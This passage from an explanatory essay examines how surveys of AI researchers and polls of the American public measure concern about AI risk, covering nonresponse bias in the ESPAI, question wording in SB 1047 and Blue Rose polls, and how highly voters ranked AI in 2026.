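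AI Impacts could compare the demographics of respondents and non-respondents because it looked up details of many people who had not answered. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But they were only about a tenth of the researchers invited, so their lower response rate cannot have changed the results much. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would make the survey understate concern.

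These checks are better than those in most surveys of AI researchers, but sex and place of study are poor proxies for opinion. Two men with degrees from the same university can disagree completely about AI, and the more worried one may be more likely to answer.

A better test would be to persuade some of the people who normally refuse to take part and see whether their answers differ. Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50. In the online exchange, the critic had proposed inviting about 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent $100, but Grace replied that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate. The 2023 payment trial could also be used to test for a difference. The $50 offer raised the response rate, so the group offered it should include more people who would not answer without payment. If that group was noticeably less worried than the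 unpaid group, the people who answered without payment were probably more worried than the average researcher. But only about 1,000 people were invited to each group, so the comparison could detect only a fairly large difference.

### Other surveys of researchers

Other surveys cannot correct the ESPAI, because most had lower response rates and all but one of those below asked different questions. Grace and colleagues describe two of them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, and Michael and colleagues surveyed computational linguistics researchers in 2022. O'Donovan and colleagues ran theirs in summer 2024. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey.

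| Survey | Target group | Responses | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | Chance of "extremely bad" long-run impact from HLMI | Median 2% |
| Michael and colleagues | 6,323 | 327 (5%) | Is an AI-caused catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agreed |
| ESPAI, 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | Chance of "extremely bad" long-run impact from HLMI | Median 5% |
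| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 analysed (4%) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 (10%) | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is the most useful comparison. It covered the same five kinds of outcome as the ESPAI, and its respondents, like those of the 2022 ESPAI, had published at NeurIPS or ICML. It also had a higher response rate. Its median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, compared with 5% in both the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI.

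Researchers' concern could have fallen and then recovered, but a difference in who answered is at least as plausible. The gap between 2% and 5% is also smaller than it looks, because the median in the 2023 ESPAI would have been below 5% if the share answering 5% or more had dropped from 58% to just under half.

Grace and O'Donovan's team disagree about each other's methods. Grace puts the response rate of the O'Donovan survey, which offered no payment, at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Their figure counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 (about 70%) finished, and the team analysed only the 4,260 who had also ticked a consent box. The ESPAI's 15% likewise counts everyone who entered any answer, so it should be compared with the 7.6%.

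O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for the probability of a catastrophe hides the diversity of researchers' views and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They coded 3,718 answers to their open question, and 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the same team, answers "Our survey suggests not".

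This goes as far beyond the evidence as "half of AI researchers" did. Someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation. No topic in the survey drew more than 11% of the answers. Bias got 4.5% and privacy 4%, which doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about either. The team also counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, although losing control of AI is one of the main routes to the catastrophe the ESPAI asks about. Answers to the open question show that existential risk is seldom researchers' main concern, but not how likely they think it is.

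Field's results could support opposite headlines, since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Most of the people Field invited were NeurIPS authors, but the rest included about 20 LinkedIn contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample and disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated. But academics agreed about as much as the whole sample that researchers should be concerned, averaging 3.95 and 3.92 respectively on a scale from 1 to 5, so the safety researchers do not account for the 77%.

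Bao and colleagues, whom O'Donovan and colleagues cite, also found mixed views of this kind in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists. The response rate was 8%, and the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

A newer survey is weak evidence that AI researchers have become more worried since the 2023 ESPAI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the survey's respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. But the surveys asked different questions and may have reached different kinds of researchers. The ESPAI's repeated rounds are better suited to detecting a change in opinion. If worried researchers are always somewhat more likely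 to respond, every round will overstate concern by a similar amount, and the trend will still be informative.

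## What polls of the public measure

Nonresponse bias also affects polls of the public, but the fiercest disputes about these polls are over question wording. Few people follow AI legislation closely, so many respondents learn what a bill does from the question about whether they support it.

### Three polls on one bill

California's SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training an AI model to have a plan for preventing mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Polls of Californians that summer had ranged from three-to-one support to clear opposition.

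The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran a poll on SB 1047 in July. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, hosts it online as *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). In August the California Chamber of Commerce publicised a poll by the firm Bold Decision, described in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). After critics attacked its polling, AIPI wrote a third questionnaire with Dean Ball, a research fellow who was sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

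| Poll | What respondents read about the bill | Support | Oppose | Neutral or not sure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Bold Decision, August | A new agency and fines for startups; arguments against only | 28% | 46% | 26% | 38% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |

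The August question did not mention safety. Respondents read that a new agency would "determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats", and that "burdensome regulations" could drive jobs out of California. Just before this, they had read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

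The Chamber told the magazine The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. That answer addresses the mention of fines but not of small startups. The magazine pointed out that the bill's $100 million threshold was higher than the estimated training cost of any known model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, said the poll described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

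AIPI's July question was fairer but not neutral. Before seeing either side's arguments, respondents read that developers would be liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". This wording makes opposing the bill sound like excusing negligence. The opponents' argument also accused supporters of "fear mongering", while the supporters' argument soberly described cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI says its purpose is to advocate oversight to reduce catastrophic risks, and it wants to "both gauge and shape public opinion".

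The joint question dropped the accusation of fear-mongering and described more of the bureaucracy, including audits and a new state board. It also included a serious argument against the bill, that it could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI. Support was still 62%. AIPI's own polls had found 65% and 70% in August, so Ball's involvement may have lowered support by a few points, far less than the 34-point gap between the joint poll and the Chamber's.

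A new state body is therefore not enough to turn Californians against the bill, and neither is the threat of companies leaving, which the July question also mentioned. The August result more likely came from that question's references to startups and bureaucrats and its lack of any stated reason for the law. But the pollsters did not assign these wordings at random, as AI Impacts does in its surveys of researchers, so the polls cannot show the effect of any single phrase. AIPI's July poll also sampled Californians in general, while the other two sampled likely voters, and legislators amended the bill during the summer. Only the August poll offered "neutral" as an answer, but that cannot explain the high opposition, because the option draws people away from both sides.

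Later questions in the joint poll suggest that some of the support was weak. When respondents read further arguments, 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When they also saw who was on each side, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. The bill's lead had shrunk from 37 points to 15, but part of that drop may come from the change in question, because agreeing more with one side is not the same as supporting a bill. AIPI's July respondents were also less sure when asked a more practical question. Although 59% supported the bill, only 47% thought their legislators should vote for it, and 38% did not know.

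### The Blue Rose dispute

Forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick one of two statements, caused a similar argument in 2026 over Blue Rose Research's slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the slides a Democratic Party messaging document.

Neither organisation is neutral. Blue Rose tests which messages win support for Democrats, and its slides end with the results of such tests. ITIF argues that technology raises living standards by raising productivity, and it promotes its own policies for workers who lose their jobs.

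ITIF's best criticism concerns a question about the government's priorities. Respondents could choose either help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited tech companies' profits, or incentives for tech companies, even if they "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". The first option won by 58% to 20%. ITIF is right that the question is loaded, because it made respondents choose between limiting company profits and losing American jobs. Someone who expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys could only pick "not sure". But ITIF quoted the second option without the part that made it attractive, that America "outcompetes the rest of the world in developing AI".

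The slides contradict two of ITIF's other charges. ITIF accused Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of elites using technology to "further stack the deck" against them, but that phrase comes from Blue Rose's summary for readers, not from a survey question. The 64% who agreed that America is "rigged for the elite" were answering a December 2025 question that did not mention AI. The question about workers and tech companies was asked in a separate survey three months later.

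ITIF also said that Blue Rose had buried its most balanced finding, that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% are pessimistic. But that finding is on the same slide as the alarming figure ITIF compares it with, under a headline that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF left out the slide's result for a question about AI's long-term impact on society, on which only 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic.

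ITIF is right to object to an advertisement that Blue Rose presents as an example of effective messaging. The script says that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, and the slide gives no source. But the advertisement comes from experiments on how well videos persuade voters, so it does not affect the opinion figures.

ITIF did not mention a stronger reason to distrust some of those figures. Blue Rose found that 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about such a job loss from any cause. Job losses caused by AI are a subset of all job losses, so naming AI seems to have prompted some of the concern.

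### What survives careful wording

In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) repeated several questions from earlier polls, with changes, to see whether the results would hold. It surveyed 2,444 American adults online and adjusted the answers to match the population.

| Question | Earlier poll | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Pause some AI research? | YouGov: 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose | 51% support, 25% oppose |
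| Regulate AI through a federal agency, as the FDA regulates drugs? | Monmouth: 55% in favour, 41% opposed | 70% yes, 21% no |
| Will AI do more good or more harm? | Monmouth: 9% more good, 41% more harm | 48% more good, 31% more harm |

One version of YouGov's question about a pause in AI development said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for one. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. Support in its poll was 7 to 10 points lower than in YouGov's, but still twice as high as opposition.

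Monmouth and Rethink Priorities got opposite results when they asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities also let respondents say that AI would do slightly more good or slightly more harm, which probably drew people away from the middle answer. Whether a poll finds that Americans expect AI to do more harm than good can therefore depend on a few words in the question and the number of answer options.

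The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) claims to have avoided such problems. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Toscano and Stone report a survey of almost 6,200 Americans that they tried to word as neutrally as possible. IFS had campaigned against preemption, a federal measure that would stop states from regulating AI. As evidence that the survey was not biased against the industry, Toscano and Stone point out that several respondents complained it favoured the industry. This is weak evidence, since people who hate AI may see a neutral question as favourable to it.

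The poll's main result, that 71% of voters view AI negatively, depends on the answers it offered. Respondents had to choose one description of AI: "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" or "exciting". Half of the 71% chose "concerning", though many people presumably find AI both concerning and intriguing.

The IFS question about jobs is better because it separates degrees of worry. In that poll, 27% of voters were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, and another 24% were a little worried. The total, 51%, is close to the 56% in the Blue Rose poll, although Blue Rose also asked about relatives and about a shorter period. A pollster who reports only "concerned" and "not concerned" may be counting many people who are only a little worried as concerned.

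Support for regulation is much more stable than any measure of mood. In the IFS survey, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children. That proposal is easy to support, but approval of penalties depended on the harm. While 70% would punish a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, only 43% would do so for wrong answers in study help. Mentioning a drawback makes little difference to support. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

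*What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise found general support for regulation, mostly in North American and European surveys. But trust in governments to regulate AI well was often low or middling. The public supports the principle of regulation more than any particular law, as the SB 1047 polls also suggest.

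### Rating an issue and ranking it

People may support AI regulation without caring much about it. Pollsters measure issue salience in three main ways, and AI looks far more important by some measures than by others.

Respondents who rate issues one at a time can call all of them important, but those who must choose one or two from a list have to leave others out. An open question gives no list, so it records only the issues people already have in mind. Earlier questions can also affect later answers. In the Economist/YouGov (2026) poll from early October, the open question about the most important issue came third and the questions on AI started at the 28th, so the AI questions could not prompt anyone to name AI.

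The figures below come from different polls on slightly different topics, but they fall steeply as the questions make it harder to say yes to everything. The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC results are from EconoTimes. The others are from Lange (2026), *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*; Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*; and Pew Research Center (2026).

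| Poll, 2026 | What respondents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Rated AI guardrails | 91% important |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October–November | Rated limits on building AI data centres | 42% very important or the most important issue |
| AP-NORC, October | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% included AI |
| The Argument, May–June | Listed their top two issues | 6% included AI |
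| Pew, July | Named one issue for candidates to discuss, in their own words | AI not among answers given by at least 4% |

The Reuters/Ipsos poll shows the effect within one group of voters. When asked for the top issue in their vote, 48% named the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. That leaves about 13% for everything else, so at least two-thirds of the 42% who rated data-centre limits so highly must have put another issue first.

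AI was a secondary issue in the November 2026 midterm elections by any of these measures. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% included the economy among their most important issues, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports from the same poll that about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted the next Congress to make new AI laws a high priority, compared with 8 in 10 for lowering the cost of living. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and Iran also topped Gallup's list. Gallup found that 30% rated data-centre construction "extremely important", compared with 47% for Iran.

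### Shallow worry or dormant worry

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Yet nearly all of them, 25% of all voters polled, did not place AI among their top two issues.

The stated fear may be shallow. By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Believing that AI will probably end humanity therefore made almost no difference to whether people treated it as a priority, and most of those who ranked AI highly must have had other reasons.

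Rethink Priorities found a similar gap in 2023. It estimated that 22% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. When asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. The researchers warned that people asked about such an unfamiliar subject may give "pseudo-opinions" formed on the spot.

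But a low ranking does not prove that people "don't care", the claim in the headline on The Argument's poll. People can fear a distant catastrophe and still vote on more immediate concerns, such as rent. The time frame matters, since the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely was 22% when Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, but 9% when it asked about the next 10.

Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, prefers the second reading, that the worry is real but will stay dormant until AI affects people's own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. AIPI similarly attributed AI's low salience in 2024 to its moderate impact so far. Both explanations are hard to test in advance. The comparison with abortion is also loose, because American voters had known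 for decades where each party stood on abortion, whereas 51% of adults told Pew Research Center in July 2026 that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

That figure may help explain the low rankings, since an issue can hardly decide a vote if the candidates do not differ on it. Politicians have had little reason to make AI an election issue. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

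Some direct evidence supports the dormant reading. Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other over the previous year, though an issue ranked that low has plenty of room to rise. Quinnipiac found that 72% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their own community, which suggests that opinions harden when AI becomes a local matter. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI already affects most.

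Toscano and Stone ran an experiment to test how a candidate's position on AI affects voting. Each respondent heard about one candidate, who was randomly assigned a party and one of three positions on AI. Candidates who supported making AI companies liable for harms to children gained support from both parties' voters. Republicans who supported preemption lost support in strongly Republican states. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions sound, but respondents only said how they would react, and they had just heard about AI and nothing about prices or the war. Toscano and Stone advise treating such self-reports with some skepticism.

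The two readings probably fit different worries. Fear of extinction looks politically shallow, since it barely affects which issues people rank first. The evidence of dormant concern is mostly about jobs, children and data centres. Repeating the same ranking question every few months could show whether these are becoming priorities, but Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI when they reviewed the field in January 2025. The 6% who put AI in their top two issues in spring 2026 can't be compared with the 35% who called it one of their most important issues in October, because the two polls asked different questions.
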